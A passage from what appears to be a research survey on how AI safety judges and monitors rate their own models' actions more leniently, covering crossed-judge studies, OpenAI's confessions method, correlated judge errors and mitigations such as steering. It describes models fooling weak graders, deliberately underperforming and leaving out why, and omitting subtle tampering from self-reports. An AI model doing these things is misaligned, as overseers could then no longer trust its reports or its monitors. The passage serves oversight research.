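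Off-policy tests can detect the effect, since ratings shifted in the computer-use scenarios, which were entirely off-policy. The essay results are poor evidence either way because a table in the paper conflicts with the text. The table lists seven of ten models as harsher on essays in their own turn, by as much as 2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B, but the text describes lower harm ratings as more common, so the table's signs may be reversed.

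### The phishing click

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), a workshop version of the study, found that models rate clicking a phishing link as less risky after being made to click it. Over 65 high-risk scenarios, the mean rating fell from 82 to 61 on a 100-point scale. The result became known as a 20% drop, but it is a drop of about 20 points, or about a quarter of the original rating.

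None of the models had chosen to click, so this shift cannot depend on a model recognising its own action. It may depend partly on timing, because the judge rated an action that nobody had taken yet in the fresh context and one that had already happened in the other formats. If nothing bad follows a click in the transcript, a somewhat lower rating could be reasonable. The code tests avoid this problem because a patch is the same before and after the model writes it.

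The workshop paper describes the effect as strongest in the same turn, but its table shows a larger fall in the previous-turn format (20.4 points) than in the same turn (15.6 points). In the 2026 version, the AUROC was lower in the same turn, but approvals rose more in the previous-turn format. Which format is worse seems to depend on the task.

### A crossed comparison of two models

A reader of the researchers' online forum post asked whether much of the effect could come from the text appearing in the context twice, rather than from the process that led up to it. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation for code, since another model's patch in the same position produced a much smaller shift in the off-policy tests. But these tests can't separate the effect of writing a patch from that of recognizing it as one's own, because a model may respond differently to an inserted patch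 that doesn't resemble its own work.

A researcher working on OpenAI's confessions, a self-reporting method discussed below, asked a different question: does a monitor rate its own model's actions as less suspicious than another model's? Comparing the averages directly would be misleading, because one model may really behave worse. The researcher therefore proposed a crossed comparison. Let S(A, B) be the average suspicion that judge A assigns to the actions of model B. Then calculate

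$$C = \frac{S(A,B) + S(B,A)}{2} - \frac{S(A,A) + S(B,B)}{2}$$

Each half of C contains each judge once and each author once. Suppose a suspicion rating is the judge's severity plus the badness of the author's actions, minus a discount d when the judge and author are the same. Severity and badness then cancel, and C equals d. For example, if judge A gives 6 to B's actions and 3 to its own, while B gives 4 to A's and 5 to its own, the average rating is 5 for the other model's actions and 4 for the judge's own, so C is 1. On average the two models favour themselves by one point, even though B rates its own actions as more suspicious than A's.

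The study's lead author replied with a grid of ratings for every pair of models. Models hardly favoured their own work in a fresh context but clearly did in the previous-turn format, which somewhat surprised the researcher who had asked. A safety check that starts a new conversation would therefore avoid most of this particular bias.

Grading in a fresh context would not necessarily avoid the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found in GPT-5, which arose without any cue about authorship. The two results can both be true, because a judge may favour its own work only when that work is wrong, and averaging over all patches would dilute that preference. The same researcher also noted that most judges scored GPT-5's patches below those of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model. If the fresh-context ratings are a poor measure of quality, they may also be too noisy to reveal a small preference.

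### Commitment as a possible cause

Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works like a commitment, much as people defend choices they have already made. A repeated mistake or familiar wording can't explain the shift, because both would also be present when the same judge grades the same text in a fresh context. But "commitment" mostly describes the pattern, and several mechanisms could produce it.

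Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested whether seeing its own first answer affects how often a language model changes it. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and then gave a final answer. The researchers either left its first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". The model switched answers 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

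The researchers then tested three explanations:

- The model might simply copy its earlier answer. On an easy task, they replaced that answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was still reading the question.
- Text in the conversation might outweigh knowledge stored in the model. They invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt, and the bias remained about as large.
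- The model might favour an answer because it is its own. When they attributed the visible answer to another model, the bias disappeared, with switching rates of 33.2% when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

The third result supports commitment, but the model may also have been treating its earlier answer as evidence. If a model usually picks the option it finds more plausible, its earlier choice is a reason to trust that option. Relying on that choice is sensible when the original evidence is gone. A judge that can read the whole patch should rely on the patch, and giving the patch extra credit because the judge wrote it would count the same evidence twice.

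The same models also overreacted to criticism. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lost about 2.6 times as much confidence after contrary advice as the advice's stated accuracy would justify. So a model may be too lenient when asked neutrally for a rating and too doubtful when a follow-up hints at a problem.

Commitment may also be weaker in newer models. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, GPT-4o adopted a planted view 90% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own past judgment, and 29% of the time when it was presented as a third party's suggestion. The effect was much smaller in newer models, which is a reason to repeat the tests by Khullar and colleagues on current systems before relying on their exact figures.

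The effect does not appear in every task. In one test, models from four families accepted or rejected edits to a draft, after a program had confirmed that the edits were real fixes. The models that had written the drafts rejected these edits about as often as fresh copies of the same models did, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest difference.

### Errors that models correct only in the user's text

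Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in two places. If a user's message contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually correct it. If the claim is at the start of the model's own response and the model has to continue from there, it often just ends the response. Tsui measured the gap as a "blind spot":

$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

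If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error appears to be its own, its blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy, 65%. Tsui tested 14 open models without extended reasoning and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The models could often recognise the mistake, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap.

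Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. Conversations used to train ordinary assistants rarely contain words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a correction, while the training data for reasoning models contains many. Two experiments support this explanation. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own turn.

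The difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning didn't help risk ratings. Tsui's models had to interrupt an answer that looked finished, without anyone asking them to check it. Khullar and colleagues directly asked their models to rate the action. Training a model to say "wait" could therefore help it interrupt its own answers without improving its risk ratings.

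Position alone had a large effect on the planted errors in Tsui's study, whereas in the other study the bias in code ratings was strongest for output the model had actually written. When Tsui tested errors that models had made themselves, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when the same text came from the user. Moving a model's output into a fresh context therefore recovers some errors, but most of the model's own mistakes may still get through. Tsui limits the claim to the text's position in the conversation, since the design cannot separate position from authorship.

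Tsui and Armstrong both looked for the effect inside models. In two small models, Tsui found an internal direction that separates text in the model's turn from text in the user's. Shifting the models' activity along this direction made them correct more of the errors in their own turn. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, forced 22 open models to answer yes or no to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed their answer to a related one. Removing a single internal direction eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model.

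However, an earlier answer did not always affect the next one in the same way. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed how the model used that direction. If risk ratings depend on a similar mechanism, the size of the bias, and perhaps its sign, could vary with the instructions a product gives its model. Armstrong varied the earlier answer but not who gave it, so the experiment shows that earlier answers matter, but not whether they matter more when they are the model's own.

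### Confessions and other follow-up reports

OpenAI's "confessions" method has a model report on its own work in the format that Khullar and colleagues warn about. After the model answers, a system message asks for a report that lists what a good answer should have done, assesses whether this answer did it, and mentions any uncertainties or judgement calls. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training rewards the report only for honesty, and that admitting to bad behaviour doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

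They argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn this reward. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat would earn more on the task by cheating. But if a false report fools the second grader half the time, and an honest report with evidence convinces it more often than that, the model would earn more on the report by being honest.

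In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words. It learned to fool a weak grader by writing the required number after each sentence, regardless of the actual count. The same weak grader also graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100% during training. In other tests, training made models more likely to admit that bad behaviour had caused them to fail an objective. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where models admitted to giving wrong answers but often left out that they had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well.

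Barak and colleagues also see an advantage in having a model report on its own output. The model that confesses has the same weights and can draw on the internal activity that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. This suggests that confessions should be more accurate about a model's own transcripts than about another model's, whereas self-attribution bias would make them less accurate. Barak and colleagues leave open which is the case.

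Both could be right about different failures. Internal access should help most with deliberate cheating and less with misjudgments about whether an action was acceptable, where leniency matters most. Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the original fault came from confusion than when it was intentional. A confession can still be useful on a borderline output if it reports that the decision was difficult, since someone else can then review the output.

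Models' self-reports can be misleading. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models given only a description of a situation understated how harmfully they would behave. Asking about a generic subject instead of the model itself removed most of the understatement. Training also appears to help. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden goals.

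OpenAI mostly tested confessions on the model's own behaviour, which avoids the problem with fixed test sets. But one critic pointed out in a forum discussion that this limits the tests to bad behaviour the model actually shows. If the model has never done anything gravely harmful, nobody can check whether it would report doing so, and inserting another model's harmful action into its turn may give a falsely reassuring result.

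The same critic argued that the reward could favor hiding subtle tampering. Suppose the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering on its own, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down. The model then gets more reward by admitting a few minor faults and leaving the tampering out. A member of the confessions team replied that they were exploring heavy penalties for omissions and graders with more computing power than the model. These measures should help with faults that a grader can eventually verify, but less with harms that even a strong grader finds hard to judge.

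A direct test would give the trained model the same transcript in two formats, as its own conversation and as pasted text in a fresh context, and compare how many known faults it reports in each. If it reports more in its own conversation, the benefit of internal access outweighs the effect of the bias. If it reports fewer, it would be safer to ask for the confession in a separate call.

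## How far safety judges agree with people and with one another

Any claim that a model grades its own harmful outputs too leniently depends on the reference score, R in the formula for B. For harm, that score must come from people, who often disagree, or from other models, which may be wrong. Researchers mostly use models, either general-purpose ones given a rubric or smaller "guard" models trained to classify answers as safe or harmful.

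### Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four guard models on 100 answers, half of which had been labelled harmful by at least two of three people. Another language model then rewrote the answers in different styles while keeping their content. People labelled the rewritten answers too, and their labels matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table compares the original answers with versions told as stories.

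| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |

Three of the four judges missed more harm in answers written as stories, and the HarmBench classifier's miss rate tripled. Using bullet points made almost no difference. Each rate comes from only 50 answers, so the increase for WildGuard is only five more misses. When the researchers altered the answers to mislead the judges, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful ones.

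Models differ in how they write, so a judge that overlooks harm in narrative prose will be lenient towards any model that writes that way. If the judge writes that way too, its leniency will look like self-preference, even though it is equally lenient towards other models with the same style.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, used harder material. They put 100 harmful requests to four open models, using methods that ranged from simply asking to automated attacks. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The scale ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Only 1,437 of the answers, or 22%, reached that threshold. The paper's text swaps this percentage with the 78% for harmless answers, but the counts are clear.

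The researchers then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on a balanced sample where guessing would score 50%, and most results were close to that. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. A different cut-off would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers, depending on the attack.

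I would be wrong to infer from this that safety judges guess at random in general.

StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the sample as harmful, so the sample is full of the hardest cases for such judges and leaves out the plain refusals that make up most attack results. It also leaves out harmful answers that StrongREJECT passed, so the results are of little use for estimating how often judges miss harmful answers.

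A single automatic reference can be badly wrong. If the four models had graded their own flagged answers and passed them all, they would have looked extremely lenient compared with StrongREJECT, yet people would have agreed with them 78% of the time.

The same errors distort research on attacks. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one answer to a request, so an attack that samples many answers has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, 500 harmless answers will produce at least one flag about 99% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, the correction moved an attack based on repeated sampling from first place to last.

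Judges do poorly in Chinese as well. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected four large models' answers to 538 risky questions and statements, and to 8,877 disguised versions of them. On the disguised versions, seven guard models caught 23% to 64% of the unsafe answers. One, PolyGuard, flagged safe answers more often (69%) than unsafe ones (43%).

Most of the reference labels in the Chinese benchmark also came from models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the answers they disagreed on. Experts inspected 40% to 80% of the disagreements but only 20% of the unanimous labels, so if all three models made the same mistake, it would usually go uncorrected.

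### Borderline outputs and different cut-offs

Yang and colleagues label an answer "disputed" if it is ambiguous or reviewers cannot settle on a verdict. Only 465 of their 37,660 answers have this label, and 365 of those come from two types of prompt that involve encoded text. The true number of borderline answers is probably higher, because the experts never saw most of the answers that the three models agreed on.

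People disagree much more often than that. For *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, 30 parents rated answers as acceptable or unacceptable. When a second parent rated the answers to 30 of the prompts, the two agreed 78% of the time, or about 0.52 after correcting for chance. A panel of three language models scored 0.55 against the parents, about the same as a second parent, and no judge can do much better than that against a single person's labels.

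On some of these answers, a judge may understand the text but apply a different rule. In one example from the Chinese benchmark, a user asked for a translation of a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed talk of its dangers, and the model translated it faithfully. The benchmark's policy treats a faithful translation of a harmful statement as unsafe, so a guard model that passed the answer was counted as wrong, though many careful people would probably have passed it too.

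A difference in cut-off can look like bias even when two judges are equally good at telling safe from harmful. Suppose both give danger scores that average 0 for clearly safe outputs, 1.5 for borderline ones and 3 for clearly harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The strict judge blocks anything above 1, and the lenient judge blocks anything above 2. Both have an AUROC of 0.98 on the clear cases, but they pass different shares of the outputs:

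| Type of output | Strict judge passes | Lenient judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 84% | 98% |
| Borderline | 31% | 69% |
| Clearly harmful | 2% | 16% |

The gap between the lenient and strict judges is widest for borderline outputs. If the lenient judge had written those outputs, comparing its grades with the strict judge's would make it seem far too easy on its own work.

The formula for B subtracts the gap on other models' outputs, but this solves the problem only if the two sets of outputs contain similar shares of borderline cases. Suppose half of the lenient judge's own outputs are borderline and half are clearly safe, while the other models' outputs are all clearly safe. The two judges' pass rates then differ by 26 points on the lenient judge's own outputs and by 14 points on the others', so B is 12 points even though the lenient judge doesn't favor its own outputs.

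To separate ability from cut-off, one can compute the sensitivity index from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Changing the cut-off changes both rates but not d′, provided the scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

Qwen3Guard can answer "disputed", and on the Chinese benchmark Yang and colleagues counted those verdicts first as safe and then as unsafe. The switch raised the catch rate from 45% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 7% to 15%, but d′ barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.30. Someone who saw only the catch rates might think they came from two judges, one much more lenient than the other.

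The index also helps explain the effect of style. When Eiras and colleagues turned answers into stories, ShieldGemma's d′ went from 1.28 to 1.23, so the judge mainly became more reluctant to flag anything. The HarmBench classifier's d′ fell from 1.95 to 1.44, so it also became worse at telling safe answers from harmful ones. These figures are rough because the samples were small.

Small differences between judges matter most when typical scores are close to the cut-off. The CAREBench panel scores answers from 1 to 5 and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a weight of 70%, GPT-5.4 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5%. An answer fails if its weighted score is 1.7 or more. If all three judges give an answer a 2, it fails, but if Opus gives it a 1, the weighted score drops to 1.3 and it passes.

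### Mistakes that judges share

A developer who distrusts self-grading can have another company's model check the answers. How much this helps depends on whether the second model catches what the first one misses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a safety judge called Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 missed about 11% of the harmful answers, so if its errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3 of those 30, but it missed 15. Together the two judges would let through 5.6% of the harmful answers, rather than the 1.2% expected from independent errors.

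When the researchers required the judge, Jev, to be 99% sure, its confident misses fell to 1.9% of harmful answers, but it had to refer 63% of all answers to another checker.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects for this:

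$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option if each picked according to the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. For questions with k options, it is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

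where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies.

In one study, nine open models marked other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

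Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but it could arise without favouritism, because similar models mark more of the same wrong answers as correct. The researchers also caution that their results are correlational and do not establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the leaderboard, so choosing a judge from another company removes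 only a small part of the overlap.

Those results come from exam questions and older models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.60. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

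Three judges with a correlation of 0.60 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3/2.2). Their majority vote matched the reference label 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%.

Some of this correlation may come from the labels. If the label on a borderline pair is wrong or arbitrary, good judges will all be marked wrong together. This is quite plausible, since three of the strongest models agree with the labels only 71% of the time. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels on another dataset barely affected the correlation between ten small open models. However, those models made many mistakes of their own, so wrong labels would affect their correlation less than that of accurate judges.

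*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a firmer reference, with 100 human labels for each item. Its nine judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. Human disagreement explained only a small part of this, so the problem is not just bad labels. The task was to decide how one sentence relates to another, so the study does not show how large the problem is when models judge harm.

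Safety judges make some of the same mistakes, though. In the tests by Schwinn and colleagues, three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. In the Chinese benchmark, each of the seven guard models missed at least 73% of the unsafe answers that hid a message in the layout of the text.

A weaker judge can sometimes add more information to a panel than another strong one. On a general preference dataset, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its accuracy on the safety pairs from 67% to 71%.

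### Studies that cross generators with judges

The clearest way to look for self-preference in judgments of harm is to have several models write answers and then have each model judge all of them. Anthropic's label tests do not do this, since no judge saw its own text. The most complete example is *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), in which three models each wrote 1,000 messages in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Each model then scored all 3,000 messages for psychological safety, from 0 (least safe) to 5 (safest).

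| Judge | Average score | Gap to other judges, all messages | Gap to other judges, own messages | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.56 | +0.70 | +0.99 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.05 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.67 | −0.64 | −0.12 | +0.8 |

From the gaps for the judges' own messages, Keeman and Keeman conclude that Gemini favours itself, while GPT and Claude are slightly self-critical. But those gaps also reflect how lenient or severe each judge is in general. Claude scored messages 0.64 points lower than the other judges did overall, but its own messages only 0.12 points lower. The last column is calculated from the paper's averages, with the other two judges as the reference. By this measure, Claude's self-preference is larger than Gemini's.

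Much of Claude's figure comes from the low scores it gave Gemini's messages, which may have been accurate. Those scores averaged 2.68. A psychologist rated 173 of the messages, and the ratings were closer to Claude's than to Gemini's on empathy and on handling a crisis, although only about 11 of them concerned a crisis.

The average over all three judges is easier to interpret because differences in severity and quality cancel out, as in the crossed comparison of two models. Same-model scores were higher on average by (0.99 − 0.12 − 0.12)/3, or 0.25 points. This suggests modest self-preference, but three models are too few to tell whether it is typical.

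The most worrying verdict in the study came from Gemini, which gave full marks for crisis handling to a Claude model's response to a user in immediate danger of self-harm. The response was warm but did not direct the user to any help. Gemini had not written it, so the score came from general leniency rather than self-preference.

Other crossed comparisons provide less evidence. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), four judges scored eight models that played criminals in a simulation. Only one of the 32 combinations paired a model with itself, and four more paired a judge with another model from the same company. None of the five stood out. Doubao-1.6 scored its own runs 3.3 points above its average score, while the other judges scored those runs 4.1 points above their averages. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three models judged their own and each other's responses to harmful requests, but the researchers considered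 15 conversations too few to draw a conclusion.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) reports no sign of self-preference when GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether replies from eight AI counsellors were harmful. The two judges agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's replies and 62% of Gemini 2.5's. However, agreement rates cannot rule out self-preference, because if each judge favoured its own model family, agreement could fall equally on both sets of replies. The low level of agreement is more informative, since for five of the eight counsellors it was statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.

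*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) points towards family bias. The small open models SmolLM2 and GLM-4 classified nearly all of their own families' answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not. They may just be bad at recognising an answer that starts with a warning and then helps anyway. Family bias would matter for CAREBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight in judging and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 2.3%. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human ratings, which should limit any bias, and Fable 5 may well be the safest model they tested.

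Yang and colleagues published the verdicts of all seven guard models on every answer, which makes a larger comparison possible, although they do not break down their results by judge and generator together. Qwen3Guard and one of the four generators come from the same developer, so anyone could use the verdicts to test for family bias, but not for self-preference in the strict sense, because none of the guard models wrote any of the answers.

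## Trials of ways to reduce the bias

Researchers have tried disguising the judge's own text, editing the judge's internal activity, adjusting its scores afterwards and changing how they ask the question. Each remedy acts on a particular cause, so one that stops a judge from recognizing its own text may do nothing when the judge repeats a mistake it made while answering. Disguising an answer also can't help a judge that is unable to tell good answers from bad ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that this inability caused most of the measured self-preference.

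### Disguising the judge's own text

Rewording is meant to stop a judge from recognising its own work, and results from Pombal and colleagues give some reason to expect it to help. They asked nine open models which programs they had written, then split the results by the answer. When judges recognised a program as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass a test it had failed as they were for programs from other model families. The ratio fell to 0.72 when they did not recognise their own program. Predictability explained less of the bias, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs that each judge found most predictable. But a judge that believes a program works may also be more willing to claim it as its own, so these results do not prove that recognition causes the leniency.

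Mahbub and Feng tested the remedy on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows results for four judges that Mahbub and Feng added as a check on their main five.

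| Judge | Picks the correct answer: before | After | Recognises its own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms removed only 4% to 9% of each judge's wrong verdicts, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The improvement was also only loosely linked to recognition, since Mistral improved the most but hardly ever recognised its own answers to begin with.

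Mahbub and Feng had 30 people compare 500 answers before and after the change, to check whether the synonyms had worked by making the judge's answers worse. The people saw no difference in quality. The synonyms also affected judgments less when the altered answer was another model's, so the effect seems specific to a judge's own text, whatever the mechanism.

Because the researchers altered only the judge's answer, the change could also make a judge abandon a correct preference. Across all questions with one right answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell the most for DeepSeek-V3, by 2.8%, even though that judge had overestimated its own win rate the most (73%, against a true rate of 66%).

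When the judge went further and paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in its own style, it chose its own wrong answer more often than before. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. This is plausible, but the judge may also weaken an argument it disagrees with when paraphrasing it, and people checked only the synonyms, not the paraphrases.

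In another test, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations, so that the correct option came with the judge's explanation and the wrong option with the other model's. The three stronger judges then chose the correct option more often. They think this shows that the judges prefer their own writing, but stronger models may also write more convincing explanations.

Restyling computer programs gave larger improvements, though the samples were small. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy when comparing its own programs with GPT-4o's rose from 39% to 50%, and with GPT-3.5's from 23% to 55%. In the GPT-3.5 comparison, its ability to recognise its own programs stayed at 14%, so something other than weaker self-recognition must have changed its verdicts.

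The paraphrasing result matters most for a safety check, because rewording a borderline answer will probably not stop the judge from rating the request as acceptable.

### Steering the judge from inside

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can shift the model's behaviour without retraining it by adding a steering vector, a list of the same length, to the activations at one layer. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built such vectors in *Breaking the Mirror* to make a judge less partial to its own news summaries.

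The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of 1,000 articles with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models voted on which summary was better. The researchers called Llama's preference for its own summary justified if the panel agreed and unjustified if the panel picked GPT-3.5's. In a third group of cases, both Llama and the panel preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

The first method takes the average activations h from examples with unbiased verdicts and subtracts the average from examples with biased ones:

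$$v = \bar h_{\text{unbiased}} - \bar h_{\text{biased}}, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + m\,v$$

The multiplier m sets the strength of the vector's effect. The second method finds v by adjusting it over 20 rounds so that, in biased cases, the judge becomes more likely to pick GPT-3.5's summary and less likely to pick its own. The researchers compared both methods with ordinary fine-tuning on the panel's votes. The last row of this table shows a hypothetical judge, added for comparison.

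| Method | Unjustified preferences reversed | Justified preferences reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaging, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| A judge that always picks the other summary | 100% | 100% | 0% |

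Steering reversed up to 97% of unjustified self-preferences. But the averaging method reversed nearly as many justified ones, so it came close to producing a judge that always rejects its own output. The optimised vector also reached 97% without labels, but it reversed about half of the judge's correct verdicts. Fine-tuning did the least damage, although the judge seems to have been tested on its training examples.

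A written reminder about self-preference reversed none of the unjustified cases but, according to the paper's table, all of the justified ones. This is hard to believe, because the judge had picked its own summary in both groups. The table's figure for the justified cases may be the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

The 97% has a more basic problem. Barzdukas and colleagues had people check 283 of the panel's votes, and they agreed with 80% overall but only 44% in the "unjustified" group, so they apparently sided with the judge in most of those cases. If steering reversed verdicts regardless of what people thought, it would have lowered the judge's agreement with people in this group from about 56% to 44%. Any method that trains on disputed labels could have this problem, and labels for borderline harm are disputed by definition.

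### Pulling judges towards a consensus

A different approach leaves the judges alone and corrects their scores. UDA, the method that Zhang and colleagues built for their ten judges, starts from ordinary Elo ratings. After each comparison, the rating R of answer i's author changes by

$$\Delta R_i = K\,(r - p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, and K (here 32) sets the size of each step. UDA changes this in four steps.

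1. The judge answers the prompt itself. A standard language tool turns that answer and the two competing answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. The algorithm measures how similar the two answers are to each other, and how similar each is to the judge's own answer.
3. A small neural network uses these measurements to choose a new K for this comparison and to replace the win or loss with a value between 0 and 1. A suspicious verdict can then count for less.
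4. During training, the network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average ratings of all ten judges. It needs no human labels.

The corrected update, as published, has no term for the judge's actual verdict. The code probably uses the verdict somewhere, because judges' ratings still differed when Zhang and colleagues removed every measurement involving the judge's own answer.

On 100 new prompts, UDA cut the spread between judges' ratings by 63%. Models had rated themselves anywhere from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' ratings, and UDA narrowed this range to between 15% below and 4% above. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. However, averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89. A developer who can run all ten judges would do better to average their ratings, so UDA is mainly useful for correcting one judge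 at a time. Zhang and colleagues also warn that UDA may over-correct good judges, because it gives every judge equal weight.

The most useful result comes from the version of the correction without measurements of the judge's own answer. The judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their ratings became less accurate, and their correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction.

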